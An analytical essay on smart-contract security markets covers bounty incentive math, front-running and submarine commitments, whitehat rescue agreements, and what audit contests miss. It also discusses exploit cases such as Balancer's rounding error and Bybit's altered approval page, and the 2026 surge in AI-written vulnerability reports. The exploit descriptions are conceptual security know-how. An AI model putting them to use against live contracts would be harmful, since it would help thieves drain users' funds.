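If three heads each fail independently on 10% of attempted attacks, at least one fails on 27.1% of them and all three fail on 0.1%, a ratio of 271.

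Now suppose a thief has found a flaw in one head. The thief can claim the bounty today or keep searching for a flaw in all of them, at the risk that an honest researcher claims the bounty first. Let *a* be the speed at which all honest researchers together find claimable flaws, divided by the speed at which the thief finds them. The thief finds full exploits *g* times more slowly than claimable flaws. In a race between two searchers who each make finds at a constant average rate, the chance of winning is the searcher's own rate divided by the sum of both. The thief therefore wins with probability 1/(*ag* + 1), and reporting pays better when

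bounty > contract's balance ÷ (*ag* + 1)

The table gives the smallest sufficient bounty for the $10 million vault when the thief is as fast as all the honest researchers combined (*a* = 1).

| Source of the gap | *g* | Smallest sufficient bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads with a majority vote, on some test data from a NASA experiment | 5 | $1.67 million |
| Two independent heads that each fail on 10% of attacks | 19 | $500,000 |
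| Three such heads | 271 | $36,800 |
| Three heads that must all agree, average over the NASA experiment's tests | 4,400 | $2,270 |

With three independent heads, the $50,000 bounty that seemed far too small for the ordinary vault is enough, even for a finder who doesn't fear legal consequences. If the thief were ten times as fast as the honest researchers, the figure in the last row would rise only to about $22,700. The first and last rows also show why the design requires unanimity. A majority vote suits an aircraft because it keeps the system running when one head fails, but in a contract it would let two faulty heads outvote the correct one.

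The result depends on the heads failing in different ways. Programmers who work separately still make some of the same mistakes, and a flaw in the specification will appear in every head. If three teams were all told to value a stablecoin at one dollar, their contracts would agree with each other even as an attacker emptied them. In the model, a purely profit-seeking finder reports a flaw shared by all heads only if the bounty exceeds the contract's whole balance, just as with an ordinary contract.

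Breidenbach and colleagues reviewed nine past smart contract failures and judged that their design would probably have prevented six. The design might have only partly addressed the two largest, both in the Parity wallet, which account for about three quarters of the money affected across all nine. It also stops the contract at any disagreement, even a harmless one, so users may temporarily lose access to their money. For a vault, this is usually better than theft, but it would be a bad tradeoff for a service that people need every minute.

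The model helps explain why sponsors of ordinary bounties pay for flaws that nobody can exploit yet. If a bounty pays nothing for half of an attack, whoever finds that half has a reason to keep it secret and look for the other. The Immunefi program pays for a flaw that allows theft only if the theft would be profitable, so people who find partial flaws have this reason not to report them.

### Hiding a claim until it is safe

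The calculation assumes that a thief who waits can lose the bounty to an honest researcher. On a public blockchain this may not happen. New transactions are visible briefly before they enter a block, and a thief can front-run them by paying a higher fee to have their own transaction processed first. A thief who finds a flaw in one head can then keep it secret, search for a full exploit, and front-run anyone else who tries to claim the bounty. The thief loses nothing by waiting, and so always gains by it unless the bounty exceeds the contract's balance.

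A standard defense is for the researcher to publish a cryptographic commitment to the report first, like the one a sponsor can publish for a planted flaw, and reveal the report later. This keeps a thief from copying a flaw they didn't know about, but it doesn't stop a thief who already knows the flaw, because the commitment itself shows that somebody is about to claim the bounty.

Breidenbach and colleagues therefore hide the commitment among ordinary payments, in what they call a submarine commitment. The researcher sends a deposit to an address that looks like a new user's but is computed from the bounty contract's address, the researcher's own address and a secret key. Hundreds of ordinary payments to new addresses take place in the same half hour, so an observer can't tell which one is the commitment. When the researcher later reveals the key, the bounty contract can verify the payment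 and collect the deposit.

A thief who can't see an honest claim coming has to keep making commitments to have a valid one ready. In an example from Breidenbach and colleagues, the bounty is $100,000, the search lasts a week, and a claimant must open each commitment within 100 blocks, or 25 minutes. They calculate that a deposit of $278 on each commitment is enough to make this strategy unprofitable. Covering the whole week would take about 400 deposits, or $111,000. A thief who stopped paying as soon as an honest claim appeared would spend less, so a cautious sponsor would ask for a larger deposit.

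Code4rena uses a simpler commitment when a flaw also affects the project from which the contest's code was copied. The researcher should tell that project first and submit to the contest only a placeholder with a vague title and a hash, a short fingerprint of the full report. The hash lets the researcher prove later what they had found when they submitted it, without showing anyone in the contest how to attack the original project.

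### Taking the money first

Some finders skip the bounty and take the funds first, which gives them a stronger position to negotiate a reward. In September 2026 a group withdrew 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, from the Liquid Network, a platform for a coin tied to bitcoin's price. The group then negotiated through messages on the blockchain, as Greig (2026) describes in *'White hat' hackers take $47 million bounty after $320 million crypto theft*. They called themselves "whitehats", hackers who break into systems to protect them, and insisted that the operator fix the flaw before they returned anything. They then sent back $266.5 million and kept about $47 million as a reward.

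Their demand for a fix made sense if others could have used the flaw. But they set their own fee, at 15% of what they had taken, when the operator had little choice. Under a program with a 10% reward capped at $1 million, a report would have earned them about a fiftieth of that.

Other attackers return everything. A thief took about $3.8 million from Near Intents, a service for exchanging assets between blockchains, and the next day its team announced that it had identified the person responsible. White reports in *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* that the thief returned all the money and admitted wrongdoing, and the team ended its investigation. Once identified, the thief had almost no chance of keeping the money. But if returning the money usually ends the matter, thieves face less legal risk than it seems, because they can give the money back if they are caught.

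Offers made after a theft can also undermine the bounty. Hydration offered its attacker a tenth of the stolen money. If the owner of the $10 million vault advertises a $50,000 bounty but is known to offer thieves 10%, a finder can expect $1 million for attacking the vault and only $50,000 for reporting the bug. After a theft, the owner may have no better option, since recovering 90% of the money is worth more than a legal claim against an unknown person. But each such deal gives the next person who finds a bug reason to expect a similar offer.

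### Rules for rescuers

A person who sees a theft in progress can sometimes use the same flaw to move the remaining money to safety. Without permission, this looks like a second theft, and Sherlock's bounty rules forbid it unless the sponsor has agreed in writing. Security Alliance's *SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor* gives the example of Nomad, which lost more than $190 million over several hours while people who could have helped held back because they lacked legal protection.

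The Security Alliance, a security coalition in the Ethereum ecosystem, wrote an agreement that lets projects give rescuers permission in advance to take funds that are under threat. It applies only when an attack is under way or imminent. Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats* warns that anyone with time to study an attack and build their own has time to call the coalition's emergency line instead. The rescuer must contact the project within six hours and send the money to a published recovery address within 72 hours of the rescue. The project then pays a reward it set beforehand and waives its own right to pursue the rescuer.

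In a lawyers' note on the agreement, Pettigrove and Bacina give the example of a reward of 10% of the rescued funds, capped at $1 million. They explain that the agreement becomes part of the website's terms of service, so users also accept rescues in advance. The agreement reduces the risk of prosecution but doesn't remove it, because a private contract doesn't bind a public prosecutor. Projects that hold over $16 billion, including the exchange Uniswap, have adopted the agreement. Lido's *Safe Harbor* extends the agreement to users' funds and the project's own treasury.

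A rescue reward could tempt someone to start an attack from one account and "rescue" the money from another. The agreement gives such a person no protection, but the project may not be able to prove that both accounts have the same owner. The Security Alliance therefore advises projects to set the rescue reward no higher than the bug bounty. Under this rule, a project with a $50,000 bounty on a vault would pay at most $50,000 for the rescue of $10 million, which may be too little to interest people who run automated rescue software and risk legal trouble. Raising the bug bounty would solve both problems, but many projects prefer not to spend the money.

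Rescue work also depends on the Security Alliance, which has little money. The organization credits its emergency line and other volunteers with recovering more than $150 million. Harrison (2026) reports in *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* that it was struggling to raise funds in November 2026. Every project benefits from having rescuers available, including projects that pay nothing to support them.

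### What publication does

Code4rena refers new researchers to its published reports for examples of good work. A beginner can look for the flaw in the same code, then compare their attempt with the winning report. Where the platform also releases rejected submissions, beginners can learn which convincing arguments were wrong.

Publication also lets outsiders check the market. Appeal comments become public with the report unless their author marked them private, so anyone can see what a judge knew before ruling. Code4rena has published data on findings and contests, and others should be able to recompute the awards from it. Consensys Diligence used about three years of its reports to study how many people a contest needs to find all the known flaws. When a sponsor keeps the findings private, outsiders can do none of this, and the sponsor's users have to trust its claim that the code is safer.

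The main danger of publishing an audit report is to projects that copied the audited code. Developers often start a new project from another project's published code and inherit its flaws. When the original's owners fix a flaw and publish the report, thieves learn what to try on every copy, and the report often includes a working exploit. The copies may already hold money, and their owners may learn of the flaw at the same time as the thieves.

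Zellic examined such a flaw in copies of a trading program named Gains. The program calculated a trader's profit from the price in a stop-loss, which is an instruction to close a losing trade at a chosen price. If a trader opened a trade at $1,000, using borrowed money that multiplied gains and losses by five, a stop-loss at $900 correctly gave a loss of 50%. But if the trader could set the stop-loss above the opening price, at $1,100, the formula would give a profit of 50% even if the market hadn't moved. Owners of other copies and thieves can both use that explanation to look for the same formula within minutes.

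Code4rena's placeholder rule protects the original project when a researcher finds the flaw in a copy. It provides no similar warning for other copies, and there may be no complete list of them. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises the same difficulty. The sponsor could warn the owners of known copies before publishing, but each additional team that knows about the flaw could leak it. Some owners can't replace their code and would have to pause the contract or ask users to withdraw their money. Thieves would see from either step that something was wrong.

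## What contests find and what they miss

A contest report lists the flaws that researchers found, and duplicate findings give only a rough estimate of how many they missed. Outsiders can also study how many researchers a contest needed and whether thieves exploit the code after launch, but both kinds of evidence are easy to misread.

### How many people a contest needs

Consensys Diligence, which also sells private audits, used three years of Code4rena reports to ask how many participants a contest needs. For each contest, a program found the smallest group of researchers who together reported every flaw. If Ana reported flaws 1, 2 and 3, Ben reported flaws 3 and 4, and eight other people reported only flaw 1, the smallest group is Ana and Ben. People who reported only minor issues are mostly missing from the analysis, because the reports often don't name them.

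The number of credited researchers per contest almost doubled, growing by about 1.2 a month, while the smallest group stayed the same size. Consensys Diligence takes this as a strong sign that sponsors could spend their money more efficiently. The growth rate is rough because it depends only on the first and last months in the data.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the smallest group needs only one finder per flaw and so can never have more members than there are flaws. Suppose the code contains ten severe flaws, and each researcher has a 2% chance of finding each one. A hundred researchers will find 8.7 of the flaws on average, and two hundred will find 9.8. The smallest group has at most ten members in either case, so in hindsight at least 90 of the hundred researchers, or 190 of the two hundred, added nothing. But nobody knows beforehand whose reports will matter, and ten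 of these researchers hired at random would find only 1.8 flaws on average.

A sponsor could try to do better than chance by choosing people with good records. To test this, Consensys Diligence rated researchers with TrueSkill, a system that treats each contest as a match and adjusts the players' ratings after it. It then added each contest's participants one at a time, starting with the highest rated, and totaled the value of the flaws they had found between them. A High was worth 9, a Medium 3 and anything else 1. The total rose quickly and then flattened, so the lowest-rated participants added little. It flattened later in larger contests. Removing the top researchers reduced the total most, but the others still found a fair share of the value.

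These results probably exaggerate how well a sponsor could choose. The analysis tested the ratings on the same contests that produced them, so one lucky contest could raise an entrant's rating. A real sponsor would have only the results of earlier contests. Even with perfect hindsight, a sponsor could not have got all eight Highs from one person in the 896-person contest that *Shuttle* describes, because the best entrants found six.

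Diminishing returns also occur outside contests. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a paper on bug bounties, cites a 1989 finding that the time needed to make software reliable is inversely proportional to the failure rate its owner will accept, so halving that rate takes twice as long. A sponsor who stops paying when new findings slow saves money but leaves in place any bugs the next searcher would have found.

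### What one strong researcher adds

Consensys Diligence also measured how much of a contest's value came from flaws that only one of the ten highest-rated researchers had reported. The average was 8.9% per researcher, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 10.8%. A contest with two Highs and six Mediums has a total value of 36 points, so 8.9% is about 3 points, or one Medium.

Two choices in the calculation push the figure up. It leaves out contests in which the researcher had no credited finding, so it overstates what a sponsor should expect when a top researcher signs up. It also measures researchers in the same contests that earned them their place in the top ten. But an average obscures the rare contest in which losing one researcher would be disastrous, as losing xuwinnie would have been in zkSync Era.

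If top researchers usually find a bug that everyone else missed, a contest without some of them has probably missed at least one. Consensys Diligence concludes that there are always more bugs to expect. I trust the general point more than the word "always", since a sponsor can't tell from the average whether its own code still has a severe flaw.

The study acknowledges that it doesn't compare contests with private audits or bounties, and that it doesn't test whether a larger or smaller pool would have changed the results. It also acknowledges that it gives every High the same value, whether the flaw threatens $10,000 or $100 million. It warns readers not to take it as a case for ending contests.

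### What the severe findings look like

*Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,361 high-severity flaws from 352 Code4rena contests held between April 2021 and October 2024. It examines 116 flaws of one type, in which a contract changes one of its records but not another that should match it. In a contest for a project named Juicebox, for example, researchers found that if a user paid for a digital collectible and chose to receive it later, the function ended before it recorded the payment, and the user lost the money.

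In 47% of the 116 cases, the contract failed to update a record after one step of a longer operation. Another 34% came from faulty logic in the update itself, such as calling functions in the wrong order. To notice such a mistake, a reader has to know which records belong together, and the programmer may never have written that down. Li and colleagues argue that existing automated tools therefore miss most of these flaws, though the tools have improved a great deal since the contests in the study.

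Contests also appear to produce more high-severity findings per project than private audits do. Qasse, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, gathered reports on 1,129 projects from Code4rena and three audit firms. Dividing their counts of the most severe findings by the number of projects gives 2.7 Highs per project at Code4rena, 1.0 at Quantstamp, 1.5 at OpenZeppelin (counting Critical and High) and 2.1 at Consensys Diligence (counting Critical and Major).

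The projects differed in size and quality, and each firm grades severity in its own way, so these ratios can't show which kind of review works better. The counts are also uncertain. Qasse and colleagues' software extracted 1,054 Highs from 386 Code4rena projects, or 2.7 per project, while Li and colleagues found 1,361 in 352 contests, or 3.9 per contest. These two counts of one platform's reports differ by about as much as some of the firms do.

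### Contests and private audits on the same code

To compare a contest directly with an audit firm, both must review the same version of the code, and neither can see the other's findings. Sherlock's *When Audits Go Head-to-Head* describes something close to this for a project called Tokemak. Sherlock reports that its contest found over three times as many issues as the audit firm Halborn, in nearly half the time. But Sherlock was selling contests, chose which cases to present, and counted trivial issues the same as severe ones.

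Zellic also warns that a platform may advertise twenty "high-severity findings" that are twenty reports of one flaw. CodeHawks' *Competitive vs Private Audits*, though sales material, admits that it is hard to say which kind of review is better. In a fair test, an independent judge would merge the duplicates and grade the findings from both kinds of review on one scale.

It would also have to count costs outside the prize pool. Len reports that the lead developer of a well-known project spent most of two working weeks answering questions from contest researchers. A private auditor usually asks through one contact person, so the sponsor answers each question once.

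Successive reviews of the same code are easier to find, but they favor whoever comes last. zkSync's contest found severe flaws in heavily audited code, which shows that the auditors had missed them but not that a contest would have done better in their place. Contests are at the same disadvantage when another review follows them. *FTSmartAudit* (2024) reports that language models found 13 flaws that were absent from Code4rena's reports on the same contracts.

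### Five kinds of loss after a review

A theft can prove that reviewers missed a flaw, but many thefts from reviewed projects are unrelated to the code the reviewers read. The table gives one case for each of five kinds of loss.

| What went wrong | Case | Loss | Review history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in scope and missed | Makina, January 20, 2026 | $4.13 million | Six audits, at least one of which covered the exploited code |
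| Code out of scope | Ekubo, May 5, 2026 | $1.42 million | A contest in late 2025, but accounts differ on whether it covered the faulty code |
| Code changed after review | Balancer v2, November 2025 | Over $121 million | A review in April 2021, before the flaw existed |
| Flaw reported but dismissed | Venus, March 15, 2026 | About $2.15 million | A contest in May 2023 that flagged the weakness |
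| Loss not caused by contract code | Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.4 billion | An audit of the wallet contract, but not of the page where staff approved transfers |

Makina's attacker borrowed $280 million for a single transaction and used it to distort a price that the program relied on. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) matches the exploited code to a version that the firm ChainSecurity had reviewed less than six months earlier, so ChainSecurity seems to have missed the flaw. But another review, by Cantina, explicitly excluded losses from this kind of price manipulation, according to the scope quoted in Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026). The same theft can therefore count as a miss for one reviewer and as out of scope for another.

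Ekubo, an exchange, is harder to classify. Code4rena's *Ekubo* (2025) announced a three-week contest with up to $176,800 for serious flaws, or $60,000 if nobody found a high-severity one. The final report from Code4rena (2025) lists four medium-severity flaws and no high-severity ones, so the smaller pool applied. Less than five months after the contest closed, attackers added extra data to the end of ordinary trade requests, which made Ekubo's routers, the contracts that pass on users' trades, take tokens from other people's wallets.

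Gattermayer and colleagues count this as inside the contest's scope, and the contest's file list does include a router. But Revoke.cash's *Ekubo Hack* reports that the attackers used gas-saving routers, which Ekubo had chosen not to have audited because it considered them low risk. Ekubo's *Audits* has no separate entry for those routers. Both accounts could be right if the gas-saving routers reused code that was in the contest. If so, the researchers read the faulty code but may not have seen it in the setting that made it dangerous.

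The flaw in Balancer, another exchange, was a rounding error. In an example from Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026), the program should have computed about 17.98 units but rounded down to 17. Such an error is harmless when a trade involves millions of units, so the attacker first drained the pools to tiny balances and then repeated the error many times. According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the code the firm reviewed in April 2021 didn't yet contain the flaw. The firm had found similar rounding problems, though, and had added an appendix on rounding to its report, so the developers had a warning about this type of mistake.

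Venus, a lending service, limited how much of a thinly traded token it would accept as security, but its program checked the limit only on ordinary deposits. An attacker instead sent tokens straight to the contract, which raised the value of an existing deposit to 3.67 times the limit, and borrowed against it. According to Venus's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, participants in the Code4rena contest had identified this route, but Venus left it open because it saw "no negative side effects".

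Code4rena's *Venus Protocol Isolated Pools Findings & Analysis Report* (2023) records that 113 researchers took part in that contest. It covered a newer part of Venus, while the loss occurred in the older core pool, which worked the same way. The Block's *Venus Protocol left with roughly $2M in bad debt* reports that a nearly identical attack had cost Venus over $700,000 on another network in February 2025. The contest worked here, since a researcher found the weakness almost three years before the theft, but the sponsor rejected the report and didn't reconsider after losing money to the same method.

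Bybit's attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which made the exchange's wallet software. They altered the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff saw a routine payment while signing over control of the wallet. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) notes that the wallet contract had been audited and the approval page had not. Having more people read the contract would not have prevented the theft, though one could also call this a scope problem, since the page was code too.

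Some well-known cases can't be placed in any row with confidence. Euler Finance, a lending service, lost $197 million in March 2023 because of an error in its contract. Beyer groups it with two other thefts and offers three possible explanations: the code changed after the audit, it was out of scope, or reviewers didn't follow every path through it. He doesn't say which applies to Euler.

### Where most of the money goes

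Gattermayer and colleagues found 135 incidents from the first half of 2026, 68 of them at projects with a public review history. In 46 of the 68, the attack fell outside what reviewers had covered, and in 20 it fell inside. They couldn't place the other two. Missed flaws are therefore a real problem, and in those 20 cases the theft typically came 18 months after the review. Two of the paper's three authors work for a firm that sells audits, and only one person labeled each case, so another reader might label some differently, as the Ekubo case shows.

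Attacks outside the scope of review caused 94% of the dollar losses at reviewed projects. Two thefts, at Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, account for most of that. The average out-of-scope attack cost about $14.8 million, compared with about $1.8 million for an in-scope attack. Without Kelp and Drift, the out-of-scope average drops to about $2.4 million.

In other counts, too, contract flaws cause many thefts but a small part of the losses. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* attributes 44 of 67 incidents to contract bugs, but only about 11% of the $764 million stolen. Beyer studied 218 incidents from January 2022 to March 2026 and found that half of the $7.76 billion lost came from stolen keys, deceived staff and similar causes, which a contest on contract code cannot prevent, whatever its prize.

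### Why "audited and still exploited" settles little

Nearly half of the incidents in Beyer's study, 105 of 218, hit projects that had been through at least one public audit. Interpreting that share requires knowing how many projects overall had an audit. *SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) provides that figure for an earlier period. Of its 776 projects, 73% had an audit. Attackers had hit 56 of the 776, and 23 of those 56, or 41%, had an audit. That amounts to 4.1% of the audited projects and 15.5% of the others.

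Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the risk by a factor of four. Their figures don't establish this, because careful teams are more likely both to buy an audit and to protect their keys. The timing is also a problem because the audit lists date from June 2022, after the attacks. An unaudited project that collapsed after a theft had no chance to buy an audit later, so it stayed in the unaudited group.

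Selection can also make reviews look worse than they are, because projects that hold more money buy more reviews and attract more thieves. Suppose 200 rich projects each buy a review, which cuts their yearly risk of theft from 20% to 10%. Another 200 projects with little money buy no reviews and have a 5% risk. In an average year, thieves would rob 20 reviewed projects and 10 unreviewed ones. Two thirds of the victims would have had a review, even though reviews prevented 20 thefts.

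Nobody can observe those 20 thefts, because a flaw that the sponsor fixes before launch causes no incident. Counting severe findings doesn't give the number either, because attackers might never have exploited some of them. Beyer cites a study of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, and attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Contest judges check reports more carefully than those tools did, so the share of contest Highs that attackers would exploit could be much larger, but no one has measured it.

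The same gap undermines claims in favor of contests. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that Immunefi partly credits bounties and audit contests for a 74% fall in losses from their 2022 peak to $680 million in 2025. Any comparison with the worst year tends to show improvement. Losses rose from $534 million in 2024 to $680 million in 2025, while contests and bounties continued as before. A few thefts account for so much of the money lost that one bad week can reverse the trend.

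### Data that would answer the question

A useful record would include every project that launched, even those that nobody attacked. For each project, it would list the money held each month, the exact version of the code in use, and the versions and files that each review covered. An analyst could then compare thefts through reviewed and unreviewed code among projects holding similar sums. This comparison still wouldn't separate the effect of review from the effect of a team's carefulness.

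A lottery would remove that difference. Subsidy programs like Arbitrum's receive more applications than they can fund, so they could choose at random among qualified projects and follow both the winners and the losers. But thefts are rare, so the lottery would need about 900 projects in each group, far more than Code4rena reviewed in its lifetime, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in yearly risk from 5% to 2.5%. If reviews really cut the risk from 15.5% to 4.1%, about 100 in each group would be enough.

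Bounty reports are a more practical measure, because severe reports are more common than large thefts. If a researcher reports a critical flaw in code that a contest covered, and the code hasn't changed since, the contest missed it. Bounty platforms could match these reports to earlier contests and publish the totals without describing any flaw. They would also have to publish how long each program had been open and how much it paid, because otherwise a contest would look worse if a well-funded bounty followed it.

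Sponsors could also plant flaws, as Gersbach and colleagues propose for a different purpose, and count how many the crowd finds. If researchers report 14 of 20 planted flaws, they missed 30% of them. The result applies to real flaws only if the planted ones are equally hard to find, and people who plant flaws tend to imitate mistakes they already know. A more realistic test would use flaws that earlier reviewers found in the same code and that the sponsor left in place for the contest.

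## When AI does the searching: report floods, fees and automatic triage

A bounty works only if the sponsor can read what people send. Writing a convincing report used to take several hours, so few people bothered unless they believed the flaw was real. A language model can now produce one almost instantly, with plausible code and a confident severity grade, whether or not the flaw exists. Checking the report still takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Agents vs. agents* (2026), the software company Elastic's account of its own bounty program.

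Suppose a bounty pays $5,000 and a careless report has a 1% chance of proving valid. The report is worth $50 on average to its sender. Someone who spends four hours writing it and values their time at $40 an hour loses $110 on average, while someone whose model writes it for a dollar gains $49 and can send a hundred more. The sponsor has to read about 100 such reports for each valid one. At Elastic's pace this takes 50 to 100 hours, which at $100 an hour costs $5,000 to $10,000, or one to two times the bounty.

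*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the change to February 2026, when more capable models were released. Reports then rose by over 100% at HackerOne, a bounty platform for ordinary software where Lee runs triage. In the third quarter, HackerOne received 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. Lee calls January 2026 part of a "human-only" era, which is too neat, because some projects had been complaining about AI-written junk since 2024. The change in early 2026 seems to be that the tools began to find real flaws in large numbers.

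The Linux kernel's security list shows both stages. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who recalls two or three reports a week about two years earlier. He recalls perhaps ten a week over the following year and attributes the whole increase to AI junk. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day, and most of them are correct. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity reported by 21 organizations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

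Sponsors therefore can't ignore the flood of reports as spam. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and its analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up closing. In decentralized finance, the temptation to submit reports that are unlikely to succeed is greater because the rewards are larger. According to The Block, Immunefi paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, or about $16,000 each. At that average, a report with a 1% chance of success has an expected payout of $160.

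### What AI tools find in contests

The workflow described in *Shuttle* shows how much the better tools have improved. In the November 2026 contest with 896 researchers, it finished third overall and tied for first in the number of High flaws found. The organizers accepted 78 of its 84 reports. A year earlier, judges in the Fusaka contest had rejected about two thirds of the reports from Kamba and Sannai's tool, mostly over wrong assumptions about trust. The comparison is loose because the two contests covered different code. But the *Shuttle* team checked its findings against the contest's scope rules before submitting them, which directly addresses that kind of mistake. The team also removed duplicates and verified the exploits, so the 93% acceptance rate reflects the whole process and not the scanner alone.

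Third place paid $1,136, or 2.3% of the $50,000 pool. For two weeks of full-time work, that would be about $14 an hour. In *Shuttle*'s tests, one scan of a project cost $4.92 in model fees on average. If this contest's code cost about the same to scan, even an average share of the pool, $56, would pay for eleven scans. A shared pool with hundreds of entrants can still attract people who run tools, but it offers little to a specialist who reads the code by hand, unless they expect to find something the tools miss.

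*Shuttle* also includes a benchmark built from public contests held in 2026 and from confidential audits. The researchers, several of whom work for the audit firm CertiK, started with a simple three-step workflow and let AI agents revise it over eight rounds, using ten projects with known flaws. They then tested the revised workflow on 13 other projects with 114 serious flaws.

| Tool | Average share of serious flaws found, 13 new projects |
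|---|---|
| Original workflow | 28.6% |
| Revised workflow, same model | 70.3% |
| Best rival tool | 44.3% |
| The same rival tool with the revised workflow's model | 24.4% |

The last two rows show that a tool's results depend heavily on the model behind it, and the first two rows show that the instructions matter at least as much. The rivals ran only once, with default settings, so a careful user might get better results from them. An AI judge decided which findings matched known flaws, though a second model gave the same answer in 58 of 60 sampled cases.

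Averages also hide large differences between projects. The revised workflow found every serious flaw in three of the 13 projects, but only 38% of the seven in another. An earlier version, tuned with fewer safeguards, found 88.5% of the flaws in the projects its developers had tuned it on and 63.9% in new ones. A sponsor who reads that a tool finds 90% of known flaws should therefore ask whose code the developers tuned it on.

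Like contest reports, the benchmark counts only flaws that somebody found and the project accepted, so a tool that matched the earlier reviewers would score 100% even if it missed other flaws. A live contest is a better test in one respect, because nobody has published the findings when the tool reads the code.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, repeats an estimate of thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to kitchen equipment. Stenberg founded the project and still leads its development. From April 2019, curl ran a bounty on HackerOne that paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%, and curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

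| Period | Reward | Where people sent reports | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Over twice the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | Too few to tell |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

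Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports are no longer a problem, although almost every report now involves AI. But the amount of reading has grown. For every 100 reports that curl received in 2025, it received about 200 in the same length of time in spring 2026. Confirmed vulnerabilities among them rose from fewer than 5 to about 31, and other reports rose from about 95 to 169. Stenberg (2026) wrote in a later post that about 43% of ordinary reports in 2026 described a bug that was not a security flaw. At that rate, 86 of the 200 reports would describe such bugs, leaving about 83 that described neither a vulnerability nor any other bug.

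By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. A long, mostly correct report about a minor flaw can take more work than an obvious fake, because somebody has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory.

Ending payments may not explain the drop in junk reports to curl, because curl changed where people sent reports on the same day and the models improved that month. In mid-February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* suspected that the drop might be a temporary effect of the move to GitHub, where AI junk had already begun to arrive. GitHub lacked tools that the project needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards.

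That reversal makes curl more informative. From March onward, people used the same platform as in 2025, and volume was higher than ever, so they had no trouble finding it. The junk reports still didn't return. The change of platform can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are better models and the missing reward.

Better models must account for much of the improvement. Reports to the kernel list also went from junk to mostly correct, and people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had noticed the same change. Bounty money can't be the whole reason for the junk of 2025. HackerOne found that report volumes had stayed flat or declined slightly at other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails.

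But some programs that kept paying also kept receiving junk. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program on October 1, 2026, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". These submissions came months after the models had improved. The most likely explanation is that better models brought curl its valid reports and the lack of a reward kept some of the junk away. The evidence for the effect of the reward is weaker, because Google's projects differ from curl in many ways besides pay.

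curl also shows that people will report flaws for nothing when finding them is cheap. This is less encouraging for anyone looking for severe ones. As of May, all the vulnerabilities that people had found in curl over the last few years were of low or medium severity, and the project had last published a high-severity one in October 2023. That may be a credit to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced that curl would bring forward its October release to fix one rather significant flaw, along with 21 less serious ones. Nobody knows whether a $50,000 reward would have brought that flaw to light a year earlier.

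Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public and has kept only high and critical ones private (Stenberg, 2026). Keeping a minor flaw secret takes the team time, and secrecy protects users less when a dozen people with similar tools can find the same flaw in a week. The policy relies on reporters to judge severity correctly before anyone else has looked, so curl lets them report privately when in doubt.

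### Fewer reports, or fewer reporters

Other sponsors have tried to keep the reward and limit who can claim it or how often. Google's pause is the most restrictive of these measures. It covers flaws in software such as the Go programming language, and Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, researchers can use Google's other programs, one of which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for fixes moves some of the work back to the sender, who has to understand the code well enough to change it. But a model can write a bad patch as easily as a bad report, and maintainers have to read those patches too.

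In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty program into a public and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Such a split may help, since Lee finds that the surge hit public programs harder than private ones. But the best new researchers have no record yet, so a program open only to established researchers would miss them. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, a small group of productive newcomers supplied part of the gain.

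*Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes a limit Apple set on how many reports each researcher may have open at once. A cap makes people send their best finding first, which suits a sponsor looking for severe flaws, but it delays the rest. Suppose *Shuttle* produced 78 valid reports for a sponsor that allowed five at a time and took two weeks to review each batch. The last batch would arrive after 30 weeks, and an attacker could exploit the unreported flaws in the meantime. A cap on each person also doesn't help when ten thousand people each send one bad report.

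Caps and bans also fail if one person can open twenty accounts. HackerOne now checks the identity of anyone who wants to submit to a bounty program, which makes caps and bans harder to evade and hinders the Sybil attacks that trouble contests. But some people who have found a real flaw won't provide identification to report it. This matters particularly for smart contracts, where many researchers work under pseudonyms and a thief can exploit a flaw without passing an identity check.

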